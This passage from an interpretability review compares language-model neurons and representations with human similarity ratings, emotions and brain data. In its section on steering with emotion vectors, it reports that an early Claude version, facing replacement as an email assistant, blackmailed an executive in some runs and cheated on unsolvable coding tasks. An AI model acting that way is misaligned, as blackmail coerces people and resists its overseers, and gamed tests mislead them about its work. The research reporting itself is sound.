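share = 100 × |E(animal) ∩ S| / |S|

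where E(animal) is the set of neurons for "animal" and S is the set shared by its four members. They compared the result with two baselines. The first paired each category word with a random list, such as "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red". The second paired it with the members of a random category, such as four items of clothing. These are some of the results for the largest model:

| Category | Real members | Random words | Random category |
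|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 76% | 9% | 13% |
| Furniture | 70% | 9% | 5% |
| Colour | 54% | 5% | 3% |
| Animal | 42% | 1% | 8% |
| Occupation | 32% | 3% | 6% |

All ten categories scored far above both baselines. The model clearly links a category word to its members, but a hierarchy also requires "animal" to relate to "dog" differently than "horse" does. A third baseline could replace "animal" with a fifth animal, such as "cow". If the neurons for "cow" included just as many of the shared neurons, the test would show only that the five words belong together.

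The pairwise overlaps suggest that this might happen. Members of a category shared more neurons with each other than with the category word; for example, "motorcycle" was closer to "bicycle" than to "vehicle". Shared topics are also a particular risk here because half the sentences for each word were factual descriptions, and one about a dog is quite likely to include the word "animal".

### Removing concreteness

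The overlap between neurons is a single number for each pair of words, and it doesn't show which attribute produced it. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the attributes responsible by removing one at a time from word vectors. If the vectors then agree less with people's judgements, the removed attribute contributed to the agreement.

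The first test used 40 German nouns that were close in meaning but differed in concreteness. Forty people each saw 247 of the 9,880 possible triplets and picked the odd one out in each. The similarity of two words was an average over the 38 possible third words. Nobody mentioned concreteness until after this task, when the same people rated how concrete each noun was.

Iaia and colleagues compared these similarities with distances between vectors from five German language models. Word2vec and fastText give each word one fixed vector, as GloVe does. The researchers took the vectors that enter the first layer of the transformers, BERT and GPT-2, before the model has combined a word with its context. The table gives the rank correlation of each model's distances with people's judgements and with differences in two attributes.

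| Model | People's judgements | Rated concreteness | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

To remove concreteness, they used other words to fit a regression that predicts a word's whole vector from its concreteness c, and subtracted the prediction:

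v′ = v − (b₀ + b₁c)

Here v is the original vector, and b₀ and b₁ are vectors that the regression estimates. The new vector v′ contains only the part of v that a straight-line relationship with concreteness cannot predict. The researchers did the same for word frequency, word length and similarity in spelling to other words.

Removing concreteness substantially lowered agreement with people, but removing the other three properties did not. Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions.

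The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Removing an attribute should lower agreement only if people's judgements and the model's distances both reflect it. In this experiment, the judgements were related to concreteness but not to frequency, length or spelling, which is unsurprising when people compare meanings. The three comparison properties therefore show that the drop for concreteness was not a side effect of the subtraction, but they do not show whether removing valence, animacy or any other part of a word's meaning would also lower agreement.

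The choice of nouns also favoured concreteness. The researchers sorted a larger pool of nouns into 19 clusters by meaning and took the 40 nouns from the cluster in which concreteness varied most. The 40 included eight very concrete nouns and eight very abstract ones. Concreteness could hardly matter among nouns that are all concrete, such as the tools and reptiles in Suresh and colleagues' study.

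Some of the drop may belong to attributes that vary with concreteness. Suppose people's similarity judgements correlated with rated concreteness at 0.50. The partial correlation between those judgements and fastText's distances, holding concreteness constant, would be

(0.51 − 0.30 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.30²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.44

which is not far below the original 0.51. Subtracting from the vectors can have a larger effect, because it also removes anything else that rises and falls with concreteness across the words used to fit the regression, such as how easily one can picture a thing. This is the problem of correlated attributes again, with vectors in place of neurons. For GPT-2, whose distances barely reflected concreteness, the attribute is unlikely to explain much of the weak agreement with people.

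This study comes closer to the fourth claim than *ExpertLens* does, because it measured how much particular attributes contribute to the match. But it did not examine neurons. It also measured how the removal affected agreement with people, not anything the model does, so it does not test whether a model uses concreteness.

### Neurons for single emotions

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, looked for neurons that respond consistently to each of six basic emotions in synthetic dialogues, and found a distinct group for each emotion. To test whether the model uses these neurons, they removed a group and measured the model's accuracy on that emotion. Accuracy dropped sharply in some cases. In others it hardly changed or rose, which they attribute to neurons with overlapping and complementary roles.

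Overlapping neurons can easily explain why accuracy stays the same when some neurons are removed, but a rise may have another cause. Suppose a test has 100 dialogues for each emotion, and the intact model labels 70 of the sad ones correctly. If removing some neurons makes the model answer "sad" more often whatever the dialogue, it may get 85 of the sad ones right but mislabel many of the others. Accuracy on sadness would rise even though the model had become worse at distinguishing sadness from other emotions. Counting how often the model wrongly answers "sad", as well as how often it is right, would reveal this.

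These results support the first two claims for some emotions, but they don't determine attribute weights. If a model lost accuracy on joy and fear but not on calm and sadness, it might depend on arousal, or it might just have more duplicate neurons for calm and sadness. Six emotions give only six accuracy losses, too few to separate the effects of several attributes.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, directly changed models' internal representations of appraisals, which are a person's evaluations of an event. Six of Li and colleagues' 14 attributes are also appraisals. The generated text changed as psychological theory predicts. This supports the second claim for attributes, but it does not show that one appraisal matters more than another.

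### Steering with emotion vectors

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) covered a much larger list of 171 emotions and studied directions in activation space instead of single neurons. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. Similar emotions had similar vectors, so the arrangement of the vectors resembles a human similarity space.

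Using stories brings back the problem of shared topics, since a vector for fear might partly represent dark houses. One of the checks largely avoids this problem. A user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice, and only the dose changes between versions, so no word in the message becomes more frightening. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model's reply.

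The researchers tested whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour by adding them to its activations. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, ranging from the appealing, such as being trusted with something important, to the repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. Adding a vector while the model read an option changed how often it chose that option, and vectors for pleasant emotions made the model choose it more often.

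In another experiment, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs over a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, while the "calm" vector made it cheat less often.

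The most convincing part of this evidence is that "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects. If adding any large vector just disrupted the model, both should have pushed its behaviour the same way. These results therefore support the second claim well for these directions, in tasks far more complex than labelling Reddit comments.

Steering results can depend on strength, much as ablation results depend on the number of neurons removed. Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector raised the rate of blackmail. With a large amount, the model revealed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who tried only one strength could conclude that anger encourages blackmail or that it does not, depending on the strength chosen.

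Steering could produce attribute weights in the way the preference experiment suggests. Each emotion's vector has some effect on the model's choices, and people can rate each emotion on valence, arousal and other attributes. Regressing the effects on all the ratings together would estimate how much each attribute contributes, using up to 171 emotions instead of 27. Anthropic reports that valence predicts the direction of the effect, which gives one attribute's weight on one task. But choosing a pleasant activity depends on pleasantness almost by definition, so other tasks would be needed before comparing the model's ranking of attributes by weight with the human one.

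### Personality traits, probes and answers

For personality, changing a probe's readout was much easier than changing the model's answers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire. Each statement belongs to one of the "Big Five" traits, which in this questionnaire are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. The model had to name the trait each statement describes, so the experiments test how a model recognises personality traits rather than what personality it has.

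Linear probes could identify the trait starting about a fifth of the way through every model tested, and they stayed accurate up to the last layer. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3-8B's activations, however, statements about different traits became more mixed in later layers. A probe can therefore still detect an attribute along a particular direction when distances on a map no longer reflect it.

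Harada and Hamada ranked Llama's feed-forward neurons by average precision for each trait. The best 1,000 neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. They then changed activations in two ways. *Boosting* set the target trait's neurons to nearly the highest values they reach on statements about that trait. *Suppressing* set the neurons of the statement's true trait to nearly the lowest values they take on other statements. An intervention succeeded if the predicted trait changed to the target, and any other wrong trait counted as spillover.

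Boosting and suppressing 30% of the neurons in layer 16 made the probe predict the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, with little spillover. Suppressing alone mostly caused spillover, with about one prediction of the target for every four that spilled over to other traits. An even spread over the four remaining traits would have given one for every three, so suppression seems to erase the true trait without favouring any particular replacement.

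The same approach had almost no effect on the model's answers when it was limited to layer 16. Harada and Hamada had to change 30% of the neurons throughout the model to shift the answers, and even then the success rate reached only about 50%. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced the answer "extraversion" instead, and attempts to induce conscientiousness or open-mindedness had only weak effects.

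The gap is real, but the probe result was close to guaranteed. A probe learns which activations accompany statements about extraversion. Setting nearly a third of a layer's neurons to the values they take on such statements is therefore very likely to make a probe that reads the layer's output predict extraversion. The researchers also used the same 60 statements to select the neurons, set the replacement values and measure the effects. With so few statements and several hundred thousand neurons, many neurons will have ranked high by chance.

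The effect on the answers is more informative because the remaining layers could compensate. Harada and Hamada suggest that they did, through processing spread over other parts of the model. But the success and spillover measures include no comparison with random neurons. Forcing an equal number of random neurons to equally extreme values would show how much of the shift comes from neurons specific to a trait.

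The study also compared the neurons selected for different traits. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to go together, and so do extraversion and open-mindedness. The overlap between neurons did not follow this pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness shared relatively few neurons, while extraversion shared more with several other traits. For every pair of traits, the top 10% of neurons overlapped much less than two random selections would.

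That low overlap follows at least partly from the ranking method. Each trait has 12 statements, and no statement belongs to two traits. If a neuron's activations rank all 12 extraversion statements first, its average precision is 1 for extraversion but at most 0.33 for agreeableness, even if the 12 agreeableness statements come next. The neurons selected for different traits would therefore overlap less than chance even if activations were random. Harada and Hamada note that their method does not look for neurons that respond to two traits, and that correlations between people's trait scores measure a different kind of relatedness from shared neurons. Those correlations show which traits tend to occur in the same people, whereas similarity judgements would show how alike people think the traits are.

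### Ten dimensions in ratings and in the brain

A comparison can also use the ratings a model gives when asked, instead of its internal activations. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions: perception, motor, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. The models received the same definitions as the people, one word at a time, and the researchers averaged five ratings for each word.

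Each model's ratings correlated significantly with people's on every dimension, except for GPT-3.5's ratings of causality. The researchers also made dissimilarity matrices of the dimensions, in which two dimensions are close if the same words score high on both. Animacy stood apart from the other dimensions in the models' matrices, while space did in people's. Later models in the series resembled people more, though agreement on emotion and animacy did not significantly improve.

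The tests of this trend used 100 values, one for each combination of a person and a model. There were only five models, so these tests have the same weakness as Li and colleagues' test across 27 tasks. The p-values show that these five models differ consistently, but not that a sixth would continue the trend. Hong and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the models' sizes to order them, and they treat this order as a rough guide to capability.

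The words came from eight stories that one speaker told while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from her or his brain activity. Twenty-two listeners heard the recording in the same kind of scanner. The analysis of each dimension had four steps:

1. For the duration of each rated word, the researchers assigned the word's rating on that dimension, and they assigned zero to the rest of the recording.
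2. They used these values to predict the speaker's brain activity.
3. They used the predicted activity of the speaker to predict the activity of each listener.
4. They calculated how much more of the listener's activity this explained than the sounds of speech alone.

Both human and model ratings explained some of the activity that the speaker and listeners shared. The patterns also predicted how well individual listeners understood the stories. Later models in the series overlapped more with people, but none matched them completely. The largest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. Hong and colleagues link these differences to the social and emotional experience that models lack.

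The fourth step gives each dimension something like a human weight. The researchers obtained one set of these weights from people's ratings and another from each model's. Both sets measure what goes on in human brains, whoever supplied the ratings, so neither is a model weight. A model could rate emotion exactly as people do but hardly use it to predict text, or rate it badly but use it constantly.

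These weights also come from analyzing one dimension at a time. The researchers subtract what the sounds explain but not what the other nine dimensions explain, so any brain activity that actually follows animacy is also attributed to socialness. Only a joint model of all ten dimensions could separate the dimensions' effects.

The rating scale may have hidden part of emotion's effect. Raters scored words from very negative to very positive, and the researchers converted the scores to a range from 1 to 7. A very unpleasant word therefore received a 1, close to the zero for silence, and a neutral word received a 4. If the brain responds strongly to both pleasant and unpleasant words, these numbers do not capture that. This makes the weight of emotion hard to compare with that of the other dimensions, but it does not explain the difference between people's ratings and the models', since it would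 affect both.

### Weights, distances and directions

The studies differ in what they examined inside the model and in what they compared with people.

| Study | Examined in the model | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Neurons for a word | Distances between words |
| Iaia and colleagues | Word vectors, with one attribute removed | Distances between words |
| Lee and colleagues | Neurons for an emotion | No human similarity judgements |
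| Tak and colleagues | Representations of appraisals | Predictions of psychological theory |
| Anthropic | Directions for an emotion | Arrangement of emotions |
| Harada and Hamada | Neurons for a trait | Correlations between traits |
| Hong and colleagues | Ratings on request | Ratings and brain activity, by dimension |

None of these studies does what Li and colleagues did, which was to measure how much a model depends on each attribute in a list and compare the results with human weights. Hong and colleagues compare two sets of contributions attribute by attribute, but both are contributions to human brain activity. Iaia and colleagues measure how much four attributes contribute to the agreement between models and people, but only one of the four, concreteness, concerns meaning.

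*ExpertLens* compares only distances. Anthropic's study compares the arrangement of its vectors with human psychology, and its steering experiments test whether those vectors affect the model's behaviour. The interventions by Lee, Tak, Harada and their colleagues test whether particular neurons or representations affect the model's behaviour, but they don't rank attributes by their importance to people.

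## What agreement with human ratings does not show

A larger study could fix the main weaknesses of the evidence so far, such as the small number of attributes and the ratings shared by both sides of the comparison. But even a near-perfect match between a model and people would not show that single neurons carry the attributes, that the model relies on the same features as people, that it arrived at the human arrangement independently, or that it would produce the same arrangement in another task.

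### From matching distances to matching neurons

Two models can arrange emotions identically without having a single neuron in common. Suppose the first has a valence neuron and an arousal neuron, whose activations equal the ratings V and A in the running example. The second has neurons u and w, whose activations come from rotating the same map by 45 degrees:

u = (V + A) / √2

w = (A − V) / √2

| Emotion | Valence neuron | Arousal neuron | Neuron u | Neuron w |
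|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 8 | 7 | 10.6 | −0.7 |
| Calm | 7 | 2 | 6.4 | −3.5 |
| Fear | 2 | 8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Sadness | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Joy and fear differ by 6 and 1 in the first model, so the straight-line distance between them is √(6² + 1²), or 6.1. In the second model they differ by 3.54 and 4.95, which also gives 6.1. Every other pair is also the same distance apart in both models, so the two dissimilarity matrices are identical and RSA gives both models the same score against any human matrix.

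Neither u nor w tracks valence or arousal alone. Neuron u runs from sadness to joy and w from calm to fear, much like the axes from depression to excitement and from contentment to distress that fit Russell's map equally well. Ablation would also affect the two models differently. Joy and fear would be nearly indistinguishable in the first model without its valence neuron. Removing u from the second model would leave joy easy to distinguish from fear but nearly indistinguishable from sadness.

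Li and colleagues ranked each neuron separately, so they did not infer neurons from overall distances. Such a ranking could still be misleading if some neurons are mixed. Across the four emotions, the mixed neuron u correlates with valence at 0.70 and with arousal at 0.63, so it could appear on the lists for both. Ablating the neurons on either list would then do damage, and the model would seem to have separate neurons for valence and arousal when it had none.

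The best defence of neurons is that a feed-forward layer applies the curve f to each one separately, so rotating the values before the curve changes the result. Suppose two neurons have values of 3 and −3, and the curve sets negative values to zero. The curve turns them into 3 and 0. Rotating the original values 45 degrees clockwise gives 0 and −4.2, and the curve turns both into zero, which erases the information. Researchers therefore call the neurons a *privileged basis*, meaning a set of axes that the network's design singles out.

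Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found evidence for this idea. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". To score the units, they used 300 pairs of phrases that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural:

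score = (a − a′) × slope

a and a′ are the unit's activations for the two phrases, and the slope is how quickly the model's preference for the right verb changes with the activation. They kept the units with the highest scores, set each of the others to its average activation, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of layer outputs. The layer's second set of weights mixes the neurons together to produce those outputs, and no activation function then acts on each output separately. This difference is expected if the neurons are a privileged basis. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

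### Are neurons natural units?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic. One of its examples was a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. For example, two neurons can store three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Reading one concept then picks up −0.5 times each of the others, but a function that sets negative values to zero removes this interference when only one concept is present. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

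By this logic, valence and arousal should rarely share neurons, since every emotion has both. But a valence neuron could easily also respond to something that seldom appears in emotional text, such as computer code.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by giving each concept its own feature. But Arora and colleagues point out that the features only approximate the original activations, some are polysemantic too, and training the autoencoders takes extra computation. In the verb task, neurons and autoencoder features gave sets of about the same size. The neuron sets were somewhat larger under an older method of estimating the slope, so this comparison also depends on the ranking method.

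In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the best-known example in 2019, an image circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape that both have.

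The superposition hypothesis also predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had neurons for broader concepts. For example, a small network may have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has several for different kinds of car.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's range. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

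The number of functions a neuron appears to have can depend on whether the two ends of an attribute are counted separately. If a neuron's activation is positive for pleasant texts and negative for unpleasant ones, counting the ends separately gives it two functions, although one attribute, pleasantness, explains both.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons (the experts) instead of through the whole layer. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

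Neurons in this model had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Rankings based on correlation or RSA don't account for where in its range a neuron is operating, so a highly ranked neuron could track valence closely across 27 emotions without reaching these extremes. Researchers should therefore compare the neuron's activations for the 27 emotions with its activations on ordinary text.

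The 92.2% may be unusually favourable to neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

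The group also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router. A neuron may respond to only a few kinds of token because the router sends it only those kinds. The group has not yet checked for this effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. If that model's router sorted texts by tone, it could make a neuron look selective for valence.

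A neuron's output can also be simpler than the list of things that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the name "John" more likely in both cases, although the two inputs seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a neuron that contributes one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

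Most methods identify attribute-selective neurons only by what activates them. A neuron that makes pleasant words more likely may not respond to pleasant texts, so choosing neurons by their outputs could produce a different list. This may help explain why steering with single neurons works well in some experiments and badly in others. Wu and colleagues chose single neurons by what activates them, and their steering failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their outputs as well as their inputs and steered models about as well as trained methods did. However, their neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

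The disagreement may come partly from studying different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the vectors passed between layers, where the need to save space is much greater, but not in the feed-forward neurons. If that is right, the rotation argument is a bigger problem for studies like Antverg and Belinkov's, which treat the 768 entries of a BERT vector as neurons, than for Li and colleagues' study of feed-forward neurons.

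Other researchers doubt that the recent results change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) argues that how interpretable neurons look depends on the data used to examine them. A neuron that follows valence in Reddit comments could have a different role in legal contracts, which a study of comments alone would miss.

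A researcher can directly test whether a model has neurons for a particular attribute, which these general arguments cannot settle. Applying one random rotation to all of a layer's activations preserves every distance between the emotions but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The researcher can then rank the mixtures by how closely they follow valence and ablate the best ones. If these mixtures follow valence as closely as the best neurons do, and ablating them does as much damage, the neurons have no special status for valence. If the neurons do clearly better, the model's representation of valence is aligned with them.

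### From matching distances to matching features

A model can agree with people about which emotions are alike while using a feature that people ignore. Suppose a model arranges emotions only by how common their names are, with invented scores of 9 for joy, 7 for calm, 3 for fear and 2 for sadness on a scale from 1 to 9. It would place joy near calm and fear near sadness, as people might.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Valence difference | Commonness difference |
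|---|---|---|---|
| Joy–calm | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Joy–fear | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Joy–sadness | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Calm–fear | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Calm–sadness | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Fear–sadness | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing commonness with the human judgements gives 12 agreements, two disagreements and one tie, for a tau-a of 0.67, the same as for valence. A model that relied only on commonness and had learned nothing about pleasantness would therefore match the human judgements as well as one that had learned the valence ratings perfectly.

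The match comes from the choice of emotions, because the pleasant ones happen to have common names. Marin Dujmović and colleagues have made this objection to RSA, arguing that systems using different features can still get a high score when those features are confounded in the stimuli. A noise ceiling does not help, because a model using the wrong feature can reach it. A Mantel test does not help either, because it would correctly find that the two matrices are related.

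Controlled stimuli can separate the two explanations. A researcher could choose one emotion of each kind:

| | Common name | Rare name |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant** | Joy | Serenity |
| **Unpleasant** | Fear | Dread |

A model that uses valence now places joy near serenity, while one that uses commonness places joy near fear. If the pleasant emotions score 8 on valence and the unpleasant ones 2, and the common names score 8 on commonness and the rare ones 2, the tau-a between the two matrices is −0.27. No model that uses only one feature can match both matrices.

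This reply works for any confound the researcher thinks of, provided the necessary concepts exist. Varying how common a word is is easy because languages have many near-synonyms. Finding a very pleasant emotion whose facial expression looks nothing like a happy face is much harder. When a confound is part of the world and not just of the word list, researchers can instead use joint regression or experiments on the model. Ablation can show that the model uses certain neurons, but not whether they track valence or something that varies with it.

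Ogg and colleagues give an example of systems that agree despite using very different information. They tested AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, without any text. The distances between its activations for photographs of objects correlated at 0.572 with people's ratings of the objects' names. The word ratings of Llama-3-8b, a language model, correlated only slightly better, at 0.586, though on a somewhat larger set of objects. AlexNet could use only pixels, while people comparing "cow" and "goat" can think of farms, milk or anything else they know.

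Categories explain much of the agreement between models and human ratings. Ogg and colleagues also compared AlexNet with people's judgements of pictures. They used two sets of photographs and separated pairs from the same category, such as two animals, from pairs in different categories.

| Photographs | All pairs | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects cut out on a grey background | 0.407 | 0.109 | 0.051 |
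| Objects in natural surroundings | 0.564 | 0.469 | 0.231 |

With the cut-out photographs, both AlexNet's similarity scores and human ratings showed two animals as more alike than an animal and a tool, but these measures agreed on almost nothing else. The correlations within and between categories were not significant. With natural photographs, much of the agreement remained within categories, so the broad division between categories cannot explain all of it.

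The equivalent check for emotions is to correlate the two matrices separately for pairs of pleasant emotions, pairs of unpleasant emotions and mixed pairs. If a model matches people only when all the pairs are analysed together, the match may just show that both separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

### From agreement to independent discovery

If a model and people arrange emotions alike, this does not show that they independently found the natural way to organise them, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Writers call joy wonderful and sadness painful, so a model that predicts their words well will pick up much of what they think about emotions.

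Some models may also have learned from the ratings themselves. SimLex-999 and MEN date from 2014, and researchers publish such tables so that others can reuse them. A model whose training text included one of these tables could produce a rating from memory. Ogg and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on existing or public datasets. There are several ways to test for memorised ratings:

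- **Search the training text.** When the text is public, a researcher can look for lines that contain both a word and its published rating. Finding the table shows that the model could have memorised it, not that it did.
- **Ask for exact values.** If a published average is 7.42, a model that knows only that joy is very pleasant might guess any value between 7 and 8. It would be right to two decimal places about once in 100 words. Thirty exact answers in 100 would be strong evidence of memorisation.
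- **Collect new ratings.** A new group of the same size, drawn from the same population, can rate the same words. A model that has learned only what people generally think should agree equally well with both groups. If it agrees better with the published group, it has probably learned that group's chance errors too.
- **Retrain without the tables.** Training two small models on the same text, one with the tables removed, would measure how much the tables contribute. This is the most direct test, but it is too expensive for large models.

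The second and third tests work even when a company keeps its training text private. The third needs well-matched raters, since a change in how people use a word could also make the new ratings differ from the old.

The problem of memorised ratings is most serious for studies that ask a model to rate words or pairs, because the model could repeat published ratings. It is less serious for Fedzechkina and colleagues' comparison of shared neurons with MEN ratings, because a memorised score for "beach" and "sand" would not obviously make the same neurons respond to sentences about each.

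Li and colleagues' results are even less likely to come from memorised ratings. RoBERTa was released in 2019, and the study's 27 emotions come from GoEmotions, published in 2020, so the ratings collected for those emotions cannot have been in RoBERTa's training text. Older ratings of words such as "joy" could have been, but memorising them would hardly explain why removing certain neurons makes RoBERTa worse at recognising remorse in a comment. The study does depend on human judgement in another way, because human raters chose the emotion labels used to train its prompts.

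GloVe vectors cannot reproduce a memorised table of human ratings, yet they achieved much of the agreement with those ratings that GPT-5-mini reached in Ogg and colleagues' word test. Memorisation could therefore explain at most some of the remaining agreement.

How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Someone who wants a model to estimate ratings for unrated words does not need it to discover anything independently, and can test it on words that have no published ratings. The claim that language contains enough information to learn about emotions is also compatible with the model learning from human descriptions, since that is what the claim means. Learning from rating tables would weaken the claim, because people do not learn about emotions by reading tables of averages.

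The claim that any learner would find the dimensions of valence and arousal is harder to support. Even with every rating table removed, the training text would still reflect how people see emotions, so the claim needs evidence from systems that learn without human descriptions. AlexNet's agreement with word ratings is a modest step in that direction for objects, although people supplied the category labels for its training. For emotions, the nearest equivalent might be a network that learns from unlabelled recordings of faces, voices and heart rates.

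### From one task to a stable structure

A model may also match people only when the questions are asked in one particular way. Suresh and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving GPT-3 and people the same three tasks, using the same 30 tools, reptiles and amphibians. GPT-3 listed features of each item, then answered 17,400 yes-or-no questions, one for every combination of item and feature. It also chose which of two words was closer to a third, and rated pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the percentage of variation in human distances between items that each set of GPT-3's distances accounted for.

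| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices between two words | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings of pairs | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3 would appear to organise these concepts much as people do if tested only with feature lists, but not if tested only with ratings. Its ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in the distances between concepts derived from its other two tasks, while people's distances from any two tasks shared at least 72% of their variation.

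Suresh and colleagues suggested that people draw on the same core of concepts in all these tasks, whereas a transformer computes each word's meaning from its context and may have no such core. A narrower explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at using rating scales. Its feature lists and choices matched people's fairly well, which would be surprising if it had no stable knowledge of tools and reptiles. Asking some of the models to reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's but made only some of these models more consistent across tasks.

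GPT-3 is now far out of date, and newer models handle rating scales much better. In Ogg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, small changes to the task made little difference to the best models. The researchers had originally given each run of a model an invented identity, such as "Ms. Olson". Removing the names raised GPT-3.5's correlation with people from 0.456 to 0.521, but GPT-5-mini's barely changed, from 0.776 to 0.774. Changing how random GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers were also had almost no effect on the correlations.

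Newer models are also very consistent across repeated runs of a task. Runs of GPT-5-mini scored about 0.95 on a measure of agreement between raters where 1 is perfect, while the eight people scored 0.49. This shows only that the model gives nearly the same answers to the same questions. GPT-3 could have given identical ratings every time and still have disagreed with its own feature lists.

Changing from words to pictures made a larger difference. People's ratings of words correlated at 0.729 with distances based on their judgements of pictures. For GPT-5-mini, the correlation between word ratings and picture ratings was 0.478 with the cut-out photographs and 0.625 with the natural ones. Its word ratings predicted people's judgements of pictures (0.749) better than its picture ratings did (0.619 and 0.690). Models agreed more with people when they first described the pictures and then rated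 the descriptions.

This comparison somewhat favours people. The human picture distances came from a very large number of odd-one-out choices covering several photographs of each object, which averages out the quirks of any one photograph. GPT-5-mini rated only one photograph of each object, so part of the gap may come from the pictures rather than the model. A fair test would give the model the same photographs and the same task as the people.

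The wording of instructions can still matter in some domains. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people in two studies of figurative sentences. Agreement was generally higher in the second study, whose revised instructions encouraged a numerical rating with a short justification. In the first, GPT-4's correlation with people ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, depending on the kind of sentence. A single score for a model's agreement with people would not show either difference.

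Testing more models does not solve this problem. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 similarity choices from each of 77 models and compared the resulting arrangements with one based on Hebart's human data. Comparing that many models can show which kinds come closest to people in this task, but not whether any of them would produce the same arrangement from ratings or feature lists.

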